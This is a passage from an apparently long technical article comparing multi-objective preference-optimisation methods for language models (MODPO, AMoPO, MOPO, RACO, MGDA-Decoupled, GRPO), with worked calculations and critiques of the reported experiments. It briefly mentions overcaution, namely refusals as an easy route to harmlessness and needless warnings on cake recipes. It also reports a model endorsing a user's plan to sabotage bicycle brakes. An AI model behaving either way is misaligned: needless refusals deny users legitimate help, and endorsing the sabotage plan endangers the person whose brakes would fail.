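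This is the margin of the weighted-sum reward, whereas loss weighting gave $-0.12$. Using safety labels and a helpfulness reward model also gives $z=+1.2$, the solution of $(z-2.4)/0.6=-2$.

Dividing by $w_1$ causes trouble when the labelled objective has a small weight. With $w_1=0.01$ and $w_2=0.99$, the best margin is a reasonable $-1.92$, but the loss multiplies every deviation from the offset by 100. An error of 0.1 in the margin changes the input to the logistic function by 10, and the gradient can be up to 100 times as large as DPO's. The helpfulness labels should hardly matter at this weight, yet they can produce the largest updates. The loss is undefined when $w_1=0$.

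In their safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoid that case by first training a DPO model on harmlessness alone. They use its implicit reward as the offset and the model itself when helpfulness has zero weight. In their question-answering experiment, they take the offset from existing scoring models and start the weights at 0.1.

If every objective has a reward model, developers can instead label the pairs at random and use the whole weighted-sum difference as the offset, which avoids the small divisor. With random labels, each response is equally likely to be marked as preferred, so the loss is lowest when $z$ equals the offset. Zhou and colleagues use this method to train on rewards that did not come from comparisons, such as scores from an error detector. The method removes DPO's seemingly built-in restriction to preference data, but it requires one more reward model.

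### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments used models of 7 billion parameters, and they are now of mainly historical interest. For safety, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and started from a reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca, the model that had written the responses. They trained models at six weights and compared MODPO with four alternatives:

- RLHF on the weighted-sum reward;
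- best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws 64 or 128 responses and returns the one with the highest weighted score;
- loss weighting;
- DPO soups, which average the parameters of models trained on one objective each.

When existing reward models supplied the labels, MODPO's front was at least as good as RLHF's and better than those of loss weighting and DPO soups. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless, so reinforcement learning finds it quickly. MODPO's lead over RLHF was larger at $\beta=0.5$ than at 0.1, but its models also drifted somewhat further from the reference model at 0.5.

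MODPO also produced the better front with the dataset's human labels. GPT-4 judged harmlessness in that test, and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating helpful answers to harmful prompts breached GPT-4's content policy.

The second task was answering questions from Wikipedia passages. Its dataset, QA-Feedback, contains human preferences between answers and labels for irrelevant, false or missing information. MODPO trained a model on the preferences, with an offset from a second model that scored one type of error. It beat RLHF for all three types at similar KL divergence. The grading used the kind of reward models that RLHF optimises directly, which makes this result stronger. Zhou and colleagues think two of the error scores, which award only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, made the reinforcement learning gradients noisier. A better-tuned RLHF baseline might therefore have narrowed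 the gap.

When human preference had a low weight, some models also scored well on both factuality and completeness by copying whole passages from the source, which avoids false statements and omissions. The researchers therefore replaced completeness with human preference in one of two tests with three objectives. MODPO's fronts were again better than RLHF's.

The claim that MODPO needs three times less compute refers to training each language model. On the safety task, MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours and RLHF took 13.8. On question answering, they took 9.4 and 34.0. A series of six safety models would take about 24 GPU-hours instead of 83. These figures leave out the reward models, which developers can train once and reuse at every weight.

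### Whether the optima are really equal

Zhou and colleagues say that MODPO is guaranteed to yield the same optimal models as RLHF on the weighted-sum reward. Their proof shows that the offset does not restrict what the language model can represent, because for any reward and any offset, some model satisfies the equation for $r_1$ above. Given the true rewards for the other objectives and unlimited judgements on varied responses, that model minimizes the loss.

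In practice the offset contains estimates, and errors in them move the optimum. The table shows the example with different estimated safety scores when the true safety difference is −2.

| Safety difference from the reward model | Offset | Margin at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (accurate) | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| −1 (gap too small) | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| −4 (scale doubled) | −2.4 | 0 |
| −6 (scale tripled) | −3.6 | −1.2 |

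The last two reward models rank the responses correctly and differ from the accurate one only in their units, yet they remove or reverse the preference for the detailed response. A weight of 0.6 therefore has no fixed meaning unless the rewards share a scale. Like MODPO, RLHF would make these mistakes with the same scores. Reward models trained on comparisons share a scale in principle, because a reward gap corresponds to a particular chance of being preferred, but a score of +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence has no such connection to people's preferences.

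A second condition is that the dataset covers the desired responses, because MODPO learns only from the responses it contains. If none of them is both helpful and safe, no label or score directly favors such a response. RLHF can generate one during training and reward it, and some later versions of multi-objective DPO also sample new responses.

The guarantee also assumes a fully optimised loss over many judgements, but each pair usually has only one label. Our own calculation shows the problem this causes. If the only helpfulness label favours the detailed response, the loss is $-\log\sigma\big((z+1.2)/0.4\big)$, which keeps falling as $z$ increases. If a developer instead trains on the one safety label, which favours the cautious response, the loss keeps falling as $z$ decreases. The two versions therefore move $z$ in opposite directions, though both would settle at +1.2 given many judgements.

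The offset then controls only how strongly the helpfulness label pushes the margin. At the start of training, this strength is 0.12, compared with 0.5 under DPO. If the detailed response were 20 points less safe, the weighted-sum reward would put the margin at $2.4-12=-9.6$, strongly in favour of the cautious response. The helpfulness label would still push the margin towards the detailed response, but with almost no strength. The margin would be pushed down only when a judge found the cautious response more helpful, which the Bradley-Terry model predicts for about one judgement in 400.

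The model therefore has to learn about safety mainly from pairs in which the more helpful response is also safer. With a safety difference of +2, the force at the start is 2.38, nearly five times that of DPO. A network that generalises well across similar pairs may still end up near the right average. Zhou and colleagues swapped the roles of the two BeaverTails label sets and found that neither arrangement was clearly better, which suggests that the problem was mild in their setting. A 2026 test on seven pairs of objectives is covered under "Whether to keep pairs on which the objectives disagree".

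### Merging models trained on one objective

MODPO needs a reward model for every objective except the labelled one, and each reward model needs its own data. It also needs a separate training run for every set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.2, two objectives require 6 runs, three require 21 and four require 56.

DPO soups reduce this to one run per objective. Developers train one model on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, then average their parameters in proportion to the weights. To change the weights, they only need to average again, without a reward model or further training. In the BeaverTails experiment, however, DPO soups produced worse fronts than MODPO at both values of $\beta$.

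Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that parameter averaging can miss the optimum. Their example has three responses and three objectives, each of which rewards a different response. The network multiplies the parameters of its two layers together, so each averaging weight is squared in the output. For objective weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal model gives the responses probabilities of 23, 32 and 45 per cent. Averaging the parameters with those weights gives 27, 30 and 42 per cent, and no other average reaches the optimum either. The error in this example is modest, and the proof does not establish how large it is in a real language model.

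The same paper gives a formula that avoids this error by averaging log-probabilities instead of parameters. Implicit rewards are log-ratios, so their margins average too. If the helpfulness model has learned a margin of 6 and the safety model a margin of −2, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a combined margin of $0.4\times6+0.6\times(-2)=+1.2$. Two ordinary DPO models can therefore be enough to construct the weighted-sum optimum. But the formula requires running both models for every answer, and normalising the probabilities exactly again means summing over all possible responses.

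### Dropping the reward models

A single training run without reward models would be cheaper still. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, propose such a method and drop the reference model as well. They build on SimPO, a variant of DPO that rewards a response by its average log-probability per token. For each objective $k$, they rewrite the prompt so that it names the objective and gives a score for it. Call $s_k(y)$ the average log-probability per token of response $y$ under that prompt. The loss is

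$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\alpha_k\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_k(y_w)-s_k(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are weights. This is still a weighted sum of losses. It differs from ordinary loss weighting because each objective has its own prompt, so the model can have a different margin for each.

AMoPO sets the weights automatically. Under each objective's prompt, it computes the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the two responses. It then draws one random number per objective from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, exponentiates the numbers, and rescales them to sum to one. If two objectives have means of 0.9 and 0.5 and the random spread is negligible, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40. The weights reflect how predictable the text is under each prompt, which has no obvious connection to how much a developer cares about the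 objective.

The loss also uses the same chosen and rejected response for every objective. It therefore cannot represent a pair in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer, so the method avoids such conflicts without resolving them.

Liu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, and reported win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks. These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

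| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 64.2 |
| AMoPO | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| AMoPO with a reference model | 43.4 | 60.0 |

The paper's headline result is an average improvement of 28.5 per cent over existing methods. Much of that comes from the comparison with ORPO, whose win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 13.1 per cent, far below the starting model's. The average is about 9.5 per cent without ORPO. The improvement over MODPO is 4.4 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.2 per cent on the 14-billion-parameter model.

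Most of AMoPO's gain on the smaller model seems to come from SimPO, which optimises a single objective and scores nearly as well. Restoring the reference model puts AMoPO below MODPO on both benchmarks. Using multiple objectives seems to matter more on the larger model, where AMoPO leads SimPO by more than 5 points on each benchmark.

The adaptive weights changed win rates by less than one point on these two models compared with equal weights. They raised win rates by about 4 points on a 32-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 13 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

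These results do not show how well AMoPO handles trade-offs. Liu and colleagues ran MODPO only at a weight of 0.5 and did not compare Pareto fronts. Scores on the three training objectives (helpfulness, correctness and instruction following) also rose together during training. In a separate check on objectives that can conflict, AMoPO's 14-billion-parameter model gave harmless answers 85 per cent of the time and MODPO's 84 per cent, but the prompts came from AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following rather than harmlessness.

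### Minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues question whether anyone can say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. Their method, MOPO, asks for a minimum level on each secondary objective and maximises the primary one. Let $P_1(\pi)$ be the average chance that a response from the model beats a comparison response on helpfulness, and let $P_2(\pi)$ be the same for safety. MOPO solves

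$$\max_\pi\ P_1(\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad P_2(\pi)\ge b$$

Here $b$ is the required level of safety, and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. The method works directly from preference labels, without reward models or the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its optimum has a familiar form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{p_1(y)+\lambda\,p_2(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

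where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the response's own chances of winning on each objective. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while safety is below $b$ and falls when there is room to spare.

Once $\lambda$ has settled, MOPO's optimum also maximises a weighted sum, although Agnihotri and colleagues criticise MODPO and similar methods for relying on one combined reward. MOPO's practical advantage is that developers state the result they want and the algorithm finds the weight. Its sum contains probabilities of winning, which flatten out for large differences, much as in loss weighting.

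Requiring a minimum score on one objective can select a model that no weighting of the objectives would. Among the imaginary models A, B and C in the first section, for example, requiring a safety score of at least 5 selects B. But if mixtures are allowed, using A for four of every seven answers and C for the other three beats B, with average scores of 6 on helpfulness and 5 on safety. MOPO's constraint applies to averages, so it would accept this mixture even though most of the answers come from A, the unsafe model.

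The practical algorithm departs from the formula in two ways. Estimates of $P_2$ from limited data contain errors, so MOPO applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate. Suitable minimums are also unknown in advance, so MOPO periodically resets each one to a fraction of the level reached by an earlier version of the model, and makes that version the new reference model. A fraction of 0.9 applied five times would let safety fall to 59 per cent of its starting level, so this schedule offers weaker protection than a fixed minimum.

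The main experiments used Anthropic HH and a set of Reddit summaries, with reward models as graders. The table gives normalised scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic HH. PARM steers a model's output with a reward model conditioned on the weights.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.38 |
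| MODPO | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| PARM | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.48 |
| MOPO | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both objectives for all three models, even though MODPO's scores are its best across the weights tried. PARM did slightly better than MOPO on Mistral. When Agnihotri and colleagues added humour as a third objective on Zephyr, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08, which was worse than DPO on the agreeing pairs alone.

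These results fit poorly with MODPO's strong performance in 2023, but the tasks, models and graders differ, and MODPO, AMoPO and MOPO each did best mainly in tests by their own developers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* presents the same MOPO algorithm, so it is not independent support.

Agnihotri and colleagues also set upper and lower limits on the length of Zephyr's answers and maximised helpfulness within them. Average lengths stayed inside every range they tried. Length is easy to measure exactly, so this test shows clearly that the constraints work on average, though not for each answer.

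## Combining the gradients of separate DPO losses

MODPO and MOPO change the loss or the target of training. Other methods keep one ordinary DPO loss per objective and change only how they combine the gradients. Their advocates argue that loss weighting fails because a weighted sum of gradients can make one objective worse even when another step would improve them all. Their remedy comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, and requires no reward models.

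### Conflicting gradients

A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the helpfulness and safety losses. Training combines them into a vector $d$ and subtracts a small multiple of $d$ from the parameters. To a first approximation, the loss on objective $k$ falls in proportion to the inner product $g_k\cdot d$, so the step improves the objective if this product is positive and harms it if the product is negative.

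Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.6,0.8)$. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) defines gradient conflict as a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients, and here the cosine is $-0.6$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, loss weighting takes the step

$$d=0.8\,g_1+0.2\,g_2=(0.68,\,0.16),\qquad g_1\cdot d=0.68,\qquad g_2\cdot d=-0.28$$

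Helpfulness improves and safety gets worse, although the step $(0.2,0.4)$ would improve both by 0.2. But a negative cosine does not always lead to harm. Loss weighting takes this step when the weights are equal, and harms safety only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.625.

Loss weighting can stall training, which is a stronger argument against it than a single step that harms safety. A developer who chose weights of 0.8 and 0.2 might accept such a step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, point out that one task's gradient can be so large that it dominates the others. The optimiser then jumps between the walls of a steep valley and makes no progress along its floor. On a test problem with two parameters, plain descent on the average loss got stuck from two of five starting points, while three methods that adjust the gradients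 always reached the Pareto front.

### MGDA and CAGrad

A model is Pareto-critical if no small step improves every objective. Equivalently, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto-critical, but a Pareto-critical model may not be on the front, just as a flat point of a single loss may not be its minimum.

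The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_k\lambda_k g_k\Big\|,\qquad \lambda_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1$$

In the example, the shortest average is $(0.2,0.4)$. Among all steps of the same length, it gives the largest improvement to the objective that improves least. If the shortest average is zero, the model is Pareto-critical and MGDA stops.

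MGDA doesn't take objective weights, so where it stops depends on where training began. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), the method that Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed, stays close to a main gradient $g_0$ instead:

$$\max_d\ \min_k\ g_k\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|$$

Setting $c=0$ gives plain gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA's direction. The original version used the average gradient as $g_0$ and left user-chosen weights to future work.

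Searching over every parameter of a language model would be impractical, but the solution has a simple form:

$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G_p}{\|G_p\|},\qquad G_p=\sum_k p_k g_k$$

The coefficients $p_k$ are non-negative, sum to one and minimise $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$. The search therefore involves only one number per objective.

In the example, with $g_0=(0.68,0.16)$ and $c=0.5$, the best coefficients are $(0,1)$, so the whole correction follows the safety gradient. The step becomes about $(0.47,0.44)$. Its inner products with the two objectives' gradients are about 0.47 and 0.07, so both objectives improve. Improving both requires $c$ to be above about 0.40, because a smaller $c$ keeps the step too close to $g_0$ to improve safety.

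### RACO line by line

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to DPO with the user's weights and add a clipping rule. They call the method RACO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of preference pairs with labels for each objective.
2. Compute each objective's DPO loss and its gradient $g_k$.
3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_k w_k g_k$, which is the step loss weighting would take.
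4. Find the CAGrad coefficients $p_k$. With two objectives, this means solving a quadratic equation and checking the endpoints.
5. Clip each coefficient to the objective's weight: $\tilde p_k=\min(p_k,w_k)$.
6. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G=\sum_k\tilde p_k g_k$.
7. Rescale $\tilde G$ to length $c\,\|g_0\|$ and add it to $g_0$. If $\tilde G$ is zero, use $g_0$ alone.
8. Subtract the result, times the step size, from the parameters.

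Chen and colleagues added line 5 because gradients in a large network are noisy, and the correction can favour too strongly an objective the user cares little about. The example contradicts their claim that clipping stops any objective from counting for more than its assigned importance. At $c=0.5$, clipping changes the coefficients from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0.2)$, but line 7 then rescales the correction to its original length, so the step is still $0.8\,g_1+0.55\,g_2$. This gives safety 41 per cent of the total, about twice its weight.

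Clipping has an effect only when the correction mixes both gradients. At $c=0.9$, the coefficients are about $(0.09,0.91)$ before clipping and $(0.09,0.20)$ after it.

| Method | Step $d$ | Helpfulness, $g_1\cdot d$ | Safety, $g_2\cdot d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.68 | −0.28 |
| CAGrad and RACO, $c=0.5$ | (0.47, 0.44) | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.9$ | (0.35, 0.69) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
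| RACO, $c=0.9$ | (0.57, 0.78) | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Without clipping, the two objectives improve equally and the user's weights have no visible effect. Clipping shifts the step back towards helpfulness, though safety still makes up 46 per cent of it.

### What the convergence theorem implies

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is Pareto-critical and also a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning that the weighted gradient $g_0$ is zero there. This holds because the correction is never longer than $c\,\|g_0\|$, with $c$ below 1, so it cannot cancel $g_0$ and is zero whenever $g_0$ is.

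Loss weighting also converges only to points where $g_0$ is zero. These points are Pareto-critical, because a step that improved every objective would also improve their weighted sum. Loss weighting is RACO with $c=0$, so the same theorem covers it. The guaranteed speed of convergence worsens in proportion to $1/(1-c^2)$, so the guarantee is best for loss weighting, where this factor is 1. At $c=0.8$, which the experiments used for some models, the factor is 2.8.

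RACO therefore does not correct the optimum of loss weighting, which averages probabilities, whereas optimizing the weighted-sum reward would average rewards. Any gain must come from the path training takes or from reaching a different critical point of the same weighted loss. Both are possible, since fine-tuning often stops before the model converges and a language model's loss can have many critical points. The theorem establishes little about either, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes exact gradients instead of estimates from small batches.

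According to their second theorem, clipping can speed up training with two objectives. The theorem compares the guaranteed reduction in weighted loss per step under RACO and unclipped CAGrad. This guaranteed reduction is larger when the correction points more closely along $g_0$. It is largest when the correction points exactly along $g_0$, in which case the update is loss weighting with a longer step. Clipping thus helps by undoing part of the correction, and the theorem gives no reason to expect RACO to reduce the weighted loss faster than loss weighting.

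The same paper illustrates this with a small example of two prompts. For each prompt, the preferred response depends on the objective. Objective 1 has a weight of 0.05 and objective 2 has a weight of 0.95.

| Training | Loss on objective 1 | Loss on objective 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Loss weighting, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
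| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Loss weighting, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

After one step, only unclipped CAGrad has improved both objectives. RACO has harmed objective 1 more than loss weighting, because its correction points in almost the same direction as $g_0$ and mainly makes the step longer. After 100 steps, loss weighting has the lowest weighted loss, which is almost the minimum. This problem has only one critical point, so all three methods would eventually converge to it. CAGrad and RACO do better on objective 1 at 100 steps because they have not yet converged.

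### Opposite labels on the same pair

Vu and colleagues showed that all objectives' gradients on a single pair lie along one line, so if two objectives label the pair oppositely, any step that helps one harms the other. Taken alone, such a pair is Pareto-critical at every margin, so MGDA would not update the model. RACO would still update it, but its correction would point directly against $g_0$. With both weights above zero, RACO's step would be the loss-weighting step multiplied by $1-c$.

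A step that improves both objectives must therefore combine different pairs. In Chen and colleagues' example, the gradients at the start are $(1,-1.76)$ for objective 1 and $(-1,0.24)$ for objective 2, with one coordinate per prompt. The signs are opposite on both prompts, yet $d=(-1,-1)$ has an inner product of 0.76 with each gradient. This direction goes against objective 1 on the first prompt and objective 2 on the second, where objective 2 loses little because the slope of its loss is small at the model's current margin. That slope does not measure how much people care about the second prompt.

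That exchange was possible because training in the example began from unequal margins. Normally every margin starts at zero, so the slopes are equal. The argument can be extended to a whole batch at this point, though neither paper does so. Let $a$ be the contribution to the batch's average margin gradient from pairs on which the objectives agree, and let $b$ be the contribution from conflicting pairs, with each margin measured in favour of the more helpful response. At the start of training,

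$$g_1=-\tfrac12(a+b),\qquad g_2=-\tfrac12(a-b),\qquad g_0=-\tfrac12\big(a+(w_1-w_2)\,b\big)$$

If every pair conflicts, $a$ is zero and the two gradients are opposites, so no step lowers both losses. At equal weights, $b$ cancels out of $g_0$, so loss weighting learns only from the agreeing pairs. MGDA takes the same first step as loss weighting if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular.

Unequal weights leave more room for improvement. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and helpfulness has the larger weight, the loss-weighting step harms safety when $(w_1-w_2)\|b\|^2>\|a\|^2$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this happens when $\|b\|^2$ exceeds $1.67\|a\|^2$. In that case, a correction can protect safety by relying more on the agreeing pairs.

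None of this applies when each objective has its own prompts and responses. In that case, conflicts arise because different pairs change the same parameters, and the gradients are not necessarily opposed.

### RACO on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO at five weights between 0.2 and 0.8. They did not run MODPO. They list it as unable to take user-specified weights, although its loss includes them.

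The first task used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. People had labelled the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two labels conflicted on 60 per cent of the pairs. RACO produced the outermost front with both Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama and a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

The measure used here says a good deal about where the gain came from. On 2,000 held-out pairs, Chen and colleagues computed $\sigma$ of the difference in log-probability between the preferred and the other summary, then averaged it for each objective. On a conflicting pair, the two objectives' scores always add up to exactly 1. If the held-out pairs conflict as often as the full dataset, the sum of the two averages is

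$$0.6+0.8\,s$$

where $s$ is the average score on agreeing pairs. A better total can come only from a higher $s$, so wherever RACO improved the total, it did so by learning the agreeing pairs better. The measure also looks only at existing summaries and does not test what the model writes.

A second test, unlike the first, used new summaries. Two scoring models rated summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the source, and RACO again had the better front on both language models. Its lead was largest at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which is consistent with the calculation above.

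The safety experiments used BeaverTails with base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. RACO's fronts were better overall when measured with the dataset's own scoring models. At high weights on harmlessness, RACO's results were more balanced than its rivals', with much higher helpfulness but slightly lower harmlessness.

GPT-5.1 also compared the responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. Each cell below gives RACO's percentage win rate against loss weighting, then against AMoPO.

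| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 63.9, 78.9 | 50.6, 59.0 | 53.0, 66.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 57.8, 43.4 | 64.5, 49.4 | 53.6, 54.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 47.6, 45.8 | 48.8, 47.0 | 54.8, 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 57.8, 66.3 | 59.0, 71.1 | 70.5, 76.5 |

RACO won 18 of the 24 comparisons. Its average win rate was about 57 per cent against loss weighting and 60 per cent against AMoPO. The unrounded percentages fall almost exactly on multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of only 83 prompts with half-points for some results. If so, the margin of error is about 11 points, and only three of the twelve results against loss weighting differ from 50 per cent by more than that.

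RACO's largest lead over loss weighting was on the Gemma base model at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. In one published example from this setting, a user says they plan to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called it a great plan, the loss-weighting model gave a muddled warning, and the RACO model told the user not to do it. Chen and colleagues selected this example, but it shows how protecting a low-weight objective can change a model's response.

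Clipping mattered most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference at 0.5. The best value of $c$ varied between models, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for both base models. Loss weighting has no comparable setting to tune, so part of RACO's advantage may come from the extra tuning. Vu and colleagues have since used RACO's update for every method they compared, so their results are not an independent test of it.

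### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (April 2026) returned to MGDA in *MGDA-DECOUPLED* and dropped user weights. They wanted to stop training from favouring the objectives that are easiest to learn. Standard MGDA has a different bias, giving most of the weight to small gradients. If $g_2$ in the earlier example were a tenth as long, MGDA would give it 94 per cent of the weight. An objective that the model has almost mastered has a small gradient, so it can halt training on the others.

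MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss when choosing the coefficients, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_k\lambda_k\frac{g_k}{\mathcal L_k}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_k\lambda_k g_k$$

An objective with a high loss and a small gradient receives a large coefficient. The ratio of loss to gradient length roughly estimates how far the model is from that objective's optimum, assuming the lowest possible loss is near zero. On a two-parameter problem whose objectives share an optimum, MGDA-Decoupled reached it in 265 steps and equal loss weighting took 1,201, while standard MGDA stalled. Because the optimum is shared, this test measures speed but not how well a method handles trade-offs. In DPO, every loss starts at 0.693, so dividing by the loss initially changes nothing.

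In the main experiment, Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models using UltraFeedback's scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the highest-scoring response in the dataset for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for overall quality. GroupDRO raises the weight of objectives with high losses, and MGDA-Normalised rescales all gradients to the same length.

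| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Loss weighting, equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled came first on both models, but it led equal loss weighting by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. It also beat loss weighting on each of the four objectives for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues take as a sign that MGDA-Decoupled gets closer to the Pareto front. On Gemma, MGDA-Normalised did worse than ordinary DPO on summed scores.

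The differences are consistent in direction, but the evidence for them is weak. The paper tests significance only against the untrained models. On Gemma, GroupDRO's gain of 1.5 points was not significant in that test, so a lead of 1.2 points over loss weighting probably would not be either. The experiment also leaves out standard MGDA, so it cannot show whether dividing by the loss helped.

UltraFeedback is also an easy case, because objectives such as honesty and truthfulness often agree and every objective uses the same pool of responses. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives are more directly opposed, as with helpfulness and harmlessness, but they did not test this. Training was unstable at lower values of $\beta$, so they used a fairly high value of 0.5. They note that this strong a pull towards the reference model can reduce conflict between gradients.

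## Whether explicit rewards and fresh samples do better than DPO

The methods described so far mostly change DPO's loss or gradients and keep its fixed set of labelled pairs. Critics who would rather replace DPO propose returning to reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning trains on explicit rewards, which are scores from a reward model, a program or an AI judge. It also scores fresh samples, which are responses the model generates during training (on-policy data). Many comparisons change both at once, so a better result for reinforcement learning doesn't show which change helped.

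### What reinforcement learning can add

An explicit reward can be anything a program can compute. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) gives the example of a classroom chatbot that should write at a level between fourth and ninth grade. A formula can score the reading level of any text, whereas people would have to label many pairs to express the same preference. The formula doesn't have to be differentiable, because reinforcement learning only compares the scores of sampled responses.

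Separate scores also let a developer change the objective weights without relabelling, which a single preference label does not allow. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) object to using one set of weights for every prompt. They argue that a mix of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task a suitable reward model. It also checks every response against hard requirements, such as a correct final answer in mathematics. A DPO developer could also label pairs differently for each task, but the labels would cover only the responses already in the dataset.

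That limitation is the main argument for fresh samples. Suppose safety training makes a model attach needless warnings to cake recipes. If no response in the dataset has this fault, no label discourages it. Reinforcement learning scores the recipes the model now writes, so a check for such warnings would lower their reward.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

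1. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses, $y_1,\dots,y_G$.
2. The reward function scores them, giving $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the response is above or below the group's average.
4. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

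$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four programs pass 10, 7, 7 and 4 out of 10 tests, their rewards are 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and their advantages are +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The update then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_j|}\min\Big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_j\Big)$$

usually with a KL penalty as well. Here $|y_j|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\rho_{j,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the response. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response gains nothing more once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. This keeps the model close to the version whose responses it is learning from until it writes new ones.

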